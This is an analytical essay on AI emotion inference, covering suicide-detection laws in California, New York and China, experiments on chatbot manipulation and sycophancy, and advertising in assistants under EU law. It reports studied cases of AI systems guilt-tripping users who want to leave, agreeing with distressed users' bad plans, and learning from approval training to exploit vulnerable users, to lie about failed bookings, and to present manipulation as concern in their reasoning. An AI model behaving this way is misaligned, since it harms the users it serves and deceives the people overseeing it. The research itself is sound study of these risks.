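Suppose a 15-year-old writes on Monday, "I don't want to be here any more," and on Tuesday asks for help with homework and adds, "I'm fine now." A human tutor who remembered Monday's message would ask again. The bill apparently bars the assistant from doing so because that message came from an earlier session. By contrast, OpenAI lets ChatGPT use context in high-risk situations even with memory turned off.

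The bill keeps the existing duty to detect suicidal thoughts but has no general safety exception to the rule on old information. New York would therefore require a companion chatbot to look for suicidal thoughts in a teenager's messages while preventing it from using some of the best evidence. A narrow exception for signs of suicide would fix this without letting companies build emotional profiles of children.

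### China's measures on human-like interaction

China's draft rules of December 2025 went further than either US law. According to Singer and Sheehan, the rules required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence on the product, as long as they protected users' privacy. If a user clearly brought up self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation.

The final measures are milder. Five Chinese agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They appear in full in a Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by a law firm. The sentence about assessing emotions and dependence is gone. Article 13 instead requires a provider to identify safety risks to users in good time, while protecting their privacy, and sets out what it must do when it finds one:

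- If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the provider must promptly generate content that calms them and encourages them to seek help.
- If a user clearly shows that they are in a life-threatening situation such as a suicide attempt, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- Under Article 18, if a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must remind them with a pop-up or similar notice that they are interacting with AI.

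The word "finds" does not seem to exempt a provider who never looks. Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence, and Article 23 requires them to assess how well they identify users in extreme situations. Both tasks require some form of emotion inference, so the rules imply a duty that the draft stated expressly. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) also summarised the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

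The draft's requirement for a human takeover is also gone. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) attributes such changes to the difficulty of meeting the draft's requirements at scale. Singer and Sheehan cite a stronger objection from the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who pointed out that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

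The final version handles the base-rate problem fairly well. A calming reply requires only a sign of extreme emotion, while contacting somebody else requires the user to have clearly shown the danger. Providers will still make mistakes, and some may contact a guardian too readily because they fear the penalties if a user comes to harm. The authorities can then order a provider to shut down the service, which would worry a company more than the maximum fine of 200,000 yuan.

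The measures may cover a general assistant, depending on how people can use it. They apply to services that imitate human personality and offer "continuous emotional interaction", including through text. They exclude question answering, work assistants and education unless these involve such interaction. The word "continuous" wasn't in the draft, and adding it excludes most work tools. An assistant sold for writing reports is harder to classify if it comforts the same user every night.

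Singer and Sheehan report that, while the rules were still a draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed treating a dialogue as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: an active ability to recognise emotion, an effect of that recognition on the output, and a structured empathetic style. The proposal shows how difficult the classification is. If a language model's internal representation of a user's emotions counts as recognition, almost every chat assistant meets the first two criteria all the time. The test would distinguish between products only if "recognition" meant a separate classifier.

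| Rule | Must the provider look for distress? | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes, in effect: it must refer users who express suicidal thoughts | Probably covered |
| New York, 2025 law | Yes, expressly | Uncertain; many are probably outside |
| New York, 2026 bill on minors | No; it restricts emotional content and the use of older personal information | Covered |
| China, final measures | Yes, by implication, and for dependence too | Covered if they offer continuous emotional interaction |

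### Whether these laws contradict the EU's doubts

Recital 44 of the AI Act describes serious concerns about the scientific basis of inferring emotions, while California requires evidence-based methods for a task that sounds very similar. At first sight, the two legislators appear to contradict each other about the science.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, partly because the duties concern different evidence. California's duty to refer begins when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, and New York's law uses the same language. A user who writes "I want to kill myself" is stating a feeling outright, and models recognise explicitly stated feelings best.

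This defence doesn't cover everything providers do. OpenAI has instructed its models to pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk, and China's rules also cover dependence, which few users state outright. An assistant that infers suicidal intent from short replies and late hours has the same accuracy problem as an employer's classifier that infers resentment from them, even if the provider means well.

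The consequences of a mistake explain more of the difference. A user who is wrongly shown a helpline number can ignore it, but an employee who is wrongly scored as frustrated may never learn of the score and can't ignore a manager who acts on it. The same classifier, with the same error rate, can therefore be acceptable in the first case and unacceptable in the second. EU law partly reflects this, since its ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has an exception for medical and safety reasons.

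So the EU's doubts do apply to some responses these laws require or allow. A guardian has power over a child much as a school does. An alert can do serious harm if it wrongly labels a teenager as suicidal, or if it correctly reveals a conflict with the parent who receives it. China's threshold of clearly shown danger gives some protection against false labels but not against revealing such a conflict.

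The duties don't remove the concern about discrimination either. In Lubrano and colleagues' small study, models were worse at inferring the feelings of participants who had a mental health diagnosis. If distress detectors have the same weakness, they will miss some of the people they are meant to identify. OpenAI's affective-use study analysed only English, so it can't show whether its classifiers work for users who write about suicide in Swahili or Hungarian.

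In Europe, data protection law is a more serious obstacle than the AI Act. The label "possible suicide risk" would be health data even if it was wrong, as 88% of the labels in the example are. A company can't rely on Californian or Chinese law as its legal basis, because the GDPR accepts only legal obligations under EU or member state law. The GDPR's exception for protecting someone's life covers health data only if the person is unable to consent. A company that wants to label users in the EU as possibly suicidal would therefore probably need their explicit consent, which is hard for a person in crisis to consider properly. The safest design would respond within the conversation and keep no label, but that would make it harder to notice a user who gets worse over several weeks.

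A company that keeps such labels must also avoid using them for anything else. A record of which users are lonely and dependent can help the company steer them back to their friends, but it also identifies the customers who would find it hardest to leave. China's measures forbid providers from making psychological control or dependence a goal of the service, and from psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. SB 243 requires operators to respond to suicidal thoughts, but doesn't forbid them from using what they learn about a user's feelings to keep that user talking.

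## Experiments on whether reading a user's feelings makes manipulation easier

An assistant may not need to read its users' feelings to manipulate them, since advertisers and political campaigns influence people without knowing their moods. Still, a company that knew which users were lonely could plausibly keep them talking more easily, just as a friend who can tell that someone is upset often knows what will sway them.

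### What an experiment would have to show

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a similar definition and separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, which the study counts as harmful even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

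To show that emotion inference makes either kind of harm worse, researchers would have to test the same system with and without access to a user's emotional state, and find that it influenced people more, or more harmfully, when it had access.

An experiment could give an assistant the goal of keeping people talking. For half of its users, the assistant would receive messages unchanged, including "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight." For the other half, software would first remove any sign of mood, so the assistant would receive "I will finish the report tonight." If the first group stayed longer and regretted it more often, emotion inference would be the likely reason. The software has to rewrite the messages because nobody can simply switch off a language model's representations of emotion.

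*The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) reports a similar comparison using a robot that talked to people about caffeine and lack of sleep. In one condition, the robot used sentences that a program had checked for emotional content. In the other, it chose from eight versions of each line to match the last emotion it had recognised. The researchers then offered participants a drink to see whether the conversation had affected what they did as well as what they said. None of the experiments on chat assistants in this section both makes this kind of comparison and measures the effect on real people.

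Three things could make an assistant manipulative: its ability to infer a user's feelings, its freedom to adapt its replies to them, and the objective a company gives it. A rule against emotion inference addresses only the first, so it matters which of the three the evidence points to.

### Guilt and curiosity at goodbye

Companion chatbots provide the clearest evidence of emotional manipulation in real products. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that pressed the user to stay, for example by implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot or hinting at something the user would miss.

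| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app, belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to some social purpose. The researchers had predicted it would behave differently because it has less reason to maximise time in the app. However, one wellness app is a small sample. Chai also did much better than PolyBuzz although both carried advertising, so the commercial incentive doesn't explain everything.

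To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with one of six fixed lines. After a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they stayed 42 seconds. The most effective line was a promise to say "one more thing", which kept people for 98 seconds and raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.6.

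The experimenters wrote the versions of the companion's last line in advance and assigned them at random, so the companion could not adapt what it said. A lonely participant was as likely as a cheerful one to get the guilt-inducing version. The system only had to detect a goodbye, which participants chose from a list. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can play on people's emotions without reading them.

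Guilt did not account for any of the effect, although the chatbot's lines suggest it would. Curiosity accounted for much of the "one more thing" result, and anger led people to write more in all the manipulative conditions, often to tell the chatbot off. About three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity line was no more effective after a 15-minute conversation than after a 5-minute one. The line was the same after both conversations and used nothing the user had said, so the result doesn't show whether knowing a user better helps. The experiment tested whether familiarity makes people easier to keep in a conversation, and ten extra minutes adds little familiarity.

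A companion chatbot that could choose its line for each user might do better. The pleading line made about a fifth of the people who stayed push back, and it made hardly anyone curious. A system that pleaded only with users it had identified as lonely could perhaps avoid annoying the rest. This is a reasonable guess about what emotion inference would add, but De Freitas and colleagues had no group in which the chatbot inferred users' emotions. The harm they measured was also small, about a minute and a half of an adult's time in a paid study.

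### Personal data and persuasion

Persuasion researchers have done more to isolate how much information about a person helps a system persuade them. Most have studied facts such as age or political views, which a company would usually know before it knew anything about the person's mood.

The largest of these trials found very little benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Some models also received the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and some had additional training on data that included age, gender and party. Averaged over all methods, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, roughly a twentieth of the 9 or so points that a typical conversation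 moved them. No single method added more than one point.

Other changes mattered more. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. For two open models, using a second model trained to predict changes of opinion to choose each reply also added 2.3 points. Both methods made the models' claims less accurate. Telling GPT-4o to argue with information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

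This is fairly good evidence against the fear that an AI will find the perfect argument for each voter. It is weaker evidence about feelings, because the models received no information about mood, and mood probably affects attitudes to rail policy less than it affects a decision to send money to a new online friend. A model without the personal data could also still read everything the participant typed, so both groups talked to a system that could pick up frustration or doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what personal data added to the conversation, which may already contain most of the useful information.

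In these experiments, a conversation with a model persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from the model adapting to the person, but a conversation also has room for many more arguments.

A smaller trial seems to point the other way. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the working-paper version of a study by Salvi and colleagues, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, one side received basic facts about its opponent, such as demographic details. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) puts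 the figure at 81.2% for the published version, which had 900 participants.

The 81.7% compares GPT-4 that had personal data with humans, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Many readers misread it as showing that the data made GPT-4 much more persuasive. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. One result being statistically significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ, especially with only a couple of hundred people in each group. The trial is compatible with both a useful gain from personal data and the tiny gain found in the larger study.

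The best evidence for personalisation comes from written messages. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* summarises four experiments by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's messages on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving were more influential when tailored to the reader's psychological profile. Such a profile is closer to emotion than age or party is, but it describes what someone is usually like, whereas a message sent late at night may reveal that they are unusually easy to persuade at that moment. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that different definitions of personalisation may partly explain why Matz and colleagues' results conflict with those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

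### A hidden goal

The DeepMind researchers gave the same model different instructions. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards that argued for one side. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of getting them to choose that side and instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to the same model with the same goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

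In the policy conversations, the explicit instructions raised the share of replies with a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. Yet the extra manipulation often made no difference to what people believed or did. On policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, and by about the same amount. On investments, both were better than the cards at getting people to stake part of a bonus, again with no clear difference between them. The version with explicit instructions was more effective in a few comparisons, such as changing which supplement people preferred.

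So giving the model a hidden goal was often enough to influence people, and telling it to work on their emotions added little. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. Akbulut and colleagues didn't assign those appeals at random, so the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. They also left for future work the cases where emotion inference seems most likely to matter, including companionship, romance, and highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people.

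All of these trials put people in a conversation meant to change their minds. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. Participants who already used another assistant could give the new one a description of themselves that the other had written. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally.

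Covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range that reached zero. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, with people from another group, had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that the difference in a hypothetical vote would be 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for open persuasion. Covert persuasion was limited mainly by a lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income.

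This result is a useful correction to the larger numbers from survey experiments, and the effect showed no sign of building up over the weeks. It is less reassuring about companion chatbots. An assistant meant to discuss basic income may wait weeks for an opening, but one meant to keep a user talking has an opening at every goodbye. People also bring up their own feelings far more readily than tax policy, so an assistant meant to exploit loneliness would not have to steer a lonely user towards the subject.

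Persuasion seems to work partly because its goal is hidden. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,500 people in the UK talked to the same persuasive chatbot. One group first saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its aim. Disclosing the persuasive intent reduced the chatbot's influence. The chatbot had no information about who had seen the card, so it could not have treated the groups differently. People who know an assistant's goal can discount what it says, whether or not it infers their emotions.

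### Sad users and agreeable models

Two experiments did vary the user's emotional state. Both measured what models wrote, and neither measured what the replies did to anyone.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, results first circulated in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained each of five models to sound warmer, using real conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the replies to be more empathetic while keeping the content. They then asked the original and warmer versions questions with known answers, on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories. To some questions, they added a sentence about how the user felt.

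The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In an example from the study, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the claim, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, blunt replies. Those versions were about as accurate as the originals or better, so training as such didn't cause the loss of accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, caused a similar but smaller and less consistent loss.

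The warm model is more likely to tell users what they want to hear when they are sad. This doesn't meet the standard for manipulation, because the model isn't steering them towards anything and nobody gains from their belief in a flat Earth. But someone would make money from the same weakness if users wanted to hear that they should keep paying for a subscription.

The original and warm versions received the same sentence about sadness and, as far as anyone knows, were equally able to notice the sadness. The training changed how they responded to it, which suggests that the problem lies in how a model learns to respond to feelings.

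Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, came closer to isolating the effect of emotion. A simulated user plans something rash, such as giving up an office job to write full-time on the strength of 500 followers and about $75 a month. The user gives the same facts over the same number of messages in two versions, one without emotion and one in which the user also talks about burnout, loneliness or desperation. In both, the user then asks the model to agree that it is a good decision.

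The researchers ran 324 conversations with six commercial models, including some in which the user gave all the facts at once. Another model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies endorsed the plan.

| Model | Without emotion | With distress |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
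| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 18.6 | 31.5 |

Five of the six models became more encouraging when the user was distressed. If this holds for real users, assistants are less likely to warn people who are distressed, even though those people need the warning most. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, so this isn't manipulation in the ordinary sense, but the emotional wording changed their advice in a harmful way.

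The scores may overstate the true effect. A supportive tone is one of the eight items in the score, each worth up to 4 points out of 32. A reply that went from no support to full support would gain 12.5 points on the 100-point scale from that item alone, almost as much as the average increase of 12.9. Some of the increase could therefore reflect kindness to a distressed user rather than approval of the plan. Feelings can also be relevant facts. Someone who can no longer bear an office job has a better reason to leave it than someone who is merely bored, even if 500 followers won't provide enough income in either case.

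Neither objection explains the difference between the models. Opus received the same messages as the others and, if anything, became slightly more cautious, though the change was too small to rule out chance. Shin and colleagues report that it treated signs of vulnerability as a reason for more care. Sonnet, from the same company, became less cautious.

### Models that learned whom to target

The best-known evidence that a model can learn to single out vulnerable people comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small open models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most approved of sensible advice, but a minority, whose backgrounds described them as gullible or overly dependent on the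 chatbot, approved when it encouraged them to give in.

Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed, because those tests include few such users. Adding safety training didn't help much. Filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in another, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned instead to talk users out of booking.

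A simple calculation shows why the model needed to tell users apart. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down is worth −1. The vulnerable 2% reward harmful encouragement and punish good advice, and the other 98% do the opposite. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, its best policy is good advice for everyone, which earns an average of

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-1) = 0.96$$

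Encouraging everyone would earn −0.96, but a model that can recognise the 2% can earn the full 1.00 by encouraging only them. With these made-up values, training on approval therefore rewards harm only when the model can identify those users.

This is the strongest argument that inference makes manipulation worse, but the model detected character traits, such as gullibility, rather than passing feelings. The users were also simulated by other language models, whose approval may be easier to win than a person's.

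The concern about training on approval soon arose in practice. Shin and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too agreeable. The update affected ordinary users in general, and the episode doesn't show that the model had learned to target anyone.

Hackenburg and colleagues later tried something similar with real people. They trained a model to predict which reply would change a given person's mind, using personal data and the recorded outcomes of real conversations. Learning from outcomes made some models more persuasive, but adding the personal data increased the effect by less than one point. This is reassuring about political opinions, but a strong effect on a susceptible 2% might not show up in an average over thousands of people, and the trial wasn't designed to find one.

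Williams and colleagues also observed that their models' written reasoning justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A developer who checked that reasoning for manipulation might therefore find only concern for the user.

### Ability, adaptation or objective

The experiments differ in what they varied, and none combines the two things that matter most here.

| Experiment | Did the user's emotional state vary by design? | Did the goal or training vary? | Effect measured on people? |
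|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | No | Yes: a line meant to detain the user, or a polite goodbye | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No, but other personal data did | Yes, in separate comparisons | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Velez and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shin and colleagues | Yes | Only in that the models differed | No |
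| Williams and colleagues | No, but susceptibility did | Yes | No, the users were simulated |

The evidence that a chatbot's objective leads to manipulation is stronger than the evidence that reading feelings does. In the goodbye experiment, a line written to keep people from leaving worked on users whose feelings the chatbot hadn't read. In the DeepMind study, a model given a hidden goal changed people's beliefs without being told to manipulate them. The simulated therapy chatbot was well behaved at first, though it could already read its users' descriptions. It began to exploit users only when its training rewarded it for gaining approval.

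Even a benign training objective can cause harm. Most people would want warmth from an assistant, but training for it made models less honest with sad users. Ifländer and colleagues, in the position paper on affective safety, argue that emotional harms often come from systems that are "performing as designed", and that these harms build up over weeks in ways that tests of single replies miss. The experiments fit the first claim well. Gradual build-up is plausible for dependence on a companion, but Velez and colleagues saw none for political persuasion, and no trial has measured it for emotional exploitation.

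The case against adapting to users is mixed. Manipulation doesn't require it, since scripted messages also work, and tailoring messages to a person's demographics and opinions adds little to political persuasion. But the warm models and five of Shin and colleagues' six models did harm by adapting, giving worse answers or riskier advice to sad or distressed users than to others. Adapting is dangerous when a model has learned to respond to sadness with agreement.

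Nobody has shown that the ability to infer feelings does harm by itself. No experiment compared a model that could read emotions with one that couldn't, and models that presumably read the same message equally well responded to it very differently. But the calculation with the vulnerable 2% suggests that the ability could still matter. A system with a bad objective may do limited damage if it has to treat everyone alike, and much more if it can identify the people who are susceptible to manipulation.

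An assistant may not need to label feelings accurately to manipulate users. In tests on real conversations, models were poor at naming users' feelings but could still predict which reply a user would prefer. An assistant trained to increase time spent in the app could learn to keep lonely users there without ever labeling them as lonely, and a ban on emotion labels wouldn't prevent that.

### How noticing feelings can protect users

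Someone who wants to avoid taking advantage of a vulnerable person first has to notice that the person is vulnerable. A decent bank clerk who sees that a customer is frantic will slow down before arranging a large transfer. An assistant that ignored all signs of emotion would treat frantic and calm customers the same way.

Claude Opus 4.8 provides the best evidence that a language model can behave like the clerk, because it was the only one of the six models that did not become more encouraging when users were distressed. This shows that reading distress doesn't have to make advice worse. It is weaker evidence that reading distress improves advice, since the drop from 10.1 to 6.9 could have been due to chance.

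A model could also be too cautious. Every scenario involved a bad plan, so the test rewarded discouragement and couldn't detect whether a model discouraged people too often. A burnt-out user with savings and a firm job offer may need encouragement, and an assistant that answered all distress with warnings would fail that user.

Companionship itself also has benefits. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. A companion probably has to respond to people's feelings to make them feel heard. The same researchers documented the manipulative goodbyes, so one product can easily both reduce loneliness and manipulate its users.

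*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial of daily chatbot conversations. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations among participants assigned personal topics and about 10% among those who could talk about anything. The support was better only for people who chose it, but it shifted preferences even among those who hadn't. An assistant that offers comfort at the first sign of sadness may therefore influence people who came for help with an unrelated task, with little benefit to them.

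Detecting distress is the most obvious protective use, but responding well to ordinary sadness probably matters to many more people. Developers can test for this by giving an assistant the same facts with and without signs of distress and checking whether the advice gets worse. Shin and colleagues needed only a few hundred conversations to do so. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a regulator or journalist could run it too.

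## Advertising in chat assistants and the EU rules against manipulation

Whether a chat assistant manipulates its users seems to depend more on the goal its company gives it than on how well it can infer their feelings. Advertising gives a company an obvious goal, and both Meta and OpenAI now make money from ads connected to what people tell their assistants.

### How Meta uses conversations

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose which posts and ads they see on its platforms. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. The company left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at launch. Meta gives the harmless example of someone who chats about hiking and may later see ads for hiking boots.

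PPC Land's *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December* reports that the change applies to voice chats as well as typed ones. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* adds that Facebook records what other people tell the assistant about a user. If a man's sister asks Meta AI how to cheer him up, Meta could therefore find out that he is lonely.

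Meta doesn't target ads using conversations about religion, political opinions, health or ethnicity, according to Swipe Insight's *Meta Uses AI Interactions to Personalize Ads and Content Recommendations*. All four are sensitive data under the GDPR. Mental health presumably counts as health, but loneliness, boredom and a bad week at work may not.

### How OpenAI chooses ads for ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in the US for people who use ChatGPT for free or on Go, an $8-a-month plan. It promised no ads on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans (quoted in Willison, 2026). So the people who see ads are mostly private users, and employees whose company pays for ChatGPT shouldn't see any.

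In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported low dismissal rates for the ads and no effect on its measures of consumer trust. In May the company announced plans to extend the ads to the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, all outside the EU. A later post, OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, promises more markets and "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

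ChatGPT matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows it, to past chats. OpenAI has promised that ads won't influence the answers, that advertisers won't see conversations, and that it won't show ads to users it believes are under 18. It also doesn't show ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

Keeping ads out of conversations about mental health requires some emotion inference, because the system has to detect when a user who was discussing a quarterly report begins to express despair. This inference protects users, and a company that stopped inferring emotions altogether would find it harder to keep its promise about ads.

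But OpenAI's promise is about where an ad appears, so it doesn't settle whether something a user writes in a sad mood on Monday can affect the ads they see on Tuesday. It also doesn't obviously cover ordinary moods. "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight" isn't about mental health, so an ad for food delivery could appear below it. An outsider couldn't tell whether that ad was matched to the late hour, the work or the user's exhaustion.

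OpenAI reports that its ads are becoming more relevant as it learns from feedback. If tired or unhappy people click on certain ads more often, a system that learns from clicks could start to show them more of those ads without labelling anyone's mood. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT does this, but it would be hard to rule out without data that only OpenAI has.

### A lonely user and a paid upgrade

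A woman in Lisbon has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for months. One Saturday she types, "Everyone has plans again, so it's just you and me." The system infers that she is lonely and immediately offers her unlimited voice calls for €20 a month. The price and terms are accurate, and she accepts. The company has set the system to make this offer when users seem lonely, but doesn't tell them about this targeting.

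The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't apply, because the system used only text. Two other prohibitions in the Act might apply. Neither depends on the kind of data a system uses, and both carry the same maximum fine as the ban on inferring emotions at work. However, Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the legislators didn't write these prohibitions with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

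### Whether the offer is illegal manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

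The offer may well be manipulative. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices include, among manipulative techniques, those that exploit psychological vulnerabilities or situations in which people are easier to influence, and an offer timed to loneliness fits that description. The offer isn't subliminal, because the woman can see it, and it isn't deceptive as long as the terms are true.

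The company would answer that it is offering a product when people have a use for it, as shops do when they sell umbrellas in the rain. Recital 29 supports this argument, because it says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A lonely person may also have more use for voice calls than someone with plans for the evening. The company has taken advantage of her if the offer works better on a lonely Saturday because she is worse at judging whether the calls are worth €20, but not if they are worth more to her then. Cancellations would be useful evidence, since people who bought because their judgement was impaired should regret it more often.

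Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can apply to manipulation that the provider didn't intend. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some into dangerous exercise that gives them heart attacks, it is illegal even though the provider never intended this. A company therefore couldn't escape the ban by showing that its assistant had learned on its own to sell to lonely people.

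Proving that the timing changed the woman's decision would require a comparison. Imagine that the company makes the offer to 10,000 users at random times and to 10,000 similar users when they seem lonely. If 200 people in the first group buy and 500 in the second, the share of purchases in the second group that is due to the timing is

$$\frac{500-200}{500} = 60\%$$

So for any one buyer, the timing was more likely than not the reason for the purchase. But some of those buyers might have bought a week later anyway, and the numbers don't show that anyone's judgement was impaired. Many companies run tests like this to improve sales, so the best evidence against the company could be in its own records.

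The case probably fails on the requirement of significant harm. The Commission looks at how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how vulnerable the people are and whether small effects add up. Twenty euros a month for something she can cancel isn't significant by that standard. The Commission also considers significant harm unlikely from a music service that infers listeners' emotions and picks songs to suit their moods while avoiding too many depressing ones.

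The answer could change if the woman kept paying for more until she was in debt, or if the calls replaced her remaining friends and she became seriously depressed. But causation would then be harder to prove, because she was lonely before the offer and OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab did not establish whether heavy use causes dependence. The Act requires only that significant harm is reasonably likely, so an authority wouldn't have to wait for her to become ill, but it would still have to connect the harm to the manipulated decision.

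A lawyer could also argue that the losses should be added together, because Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to a "group of persons". A company that took €20 a month from each of 100,000 lonely people would collect €24 million a year. A court might accept this argument, particularly since the Commission counts scale as a factor, but it would be a large step because it could turn many mildly unfair sales tactics into violations of the AI Act.

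### Whether loneliness counts as a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) looks like a better fit because it bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. An authority wouldn't need to prove that the system used a manipulative technique or appreciably impaired the woman's ability to make an informed decision, but it would still need to prove material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

But the vulnerability has to result from age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The European Commission says this can include temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt, but not loneliness, because anyone can experience it. It notes that Article 5(1)(a) may cover exploiting loneliness instead. On the Commission's reading, the rule about vulnerability doesn't protect the woman in Lisbon.

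It might protect her if she were 85, or if she had long-term depression that amounted to a disability. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities that exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. The same offer, made at the same moment, could therefore be legal or illegal depending on why the user is lonely, and the company may not know the reason.

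The Commission's reading of the words is sensible, since loneliness isn't a social situation in the way being a refugee is. But it excludes loneliness, which is the vulnerability companion chatbots are best placed to exploit.

### Unfair commercial practices

Consumer law has a much lower threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort consumers' decisions. It doesn't require proof of significant harm, so losing €20 to an unfair practice is enough.

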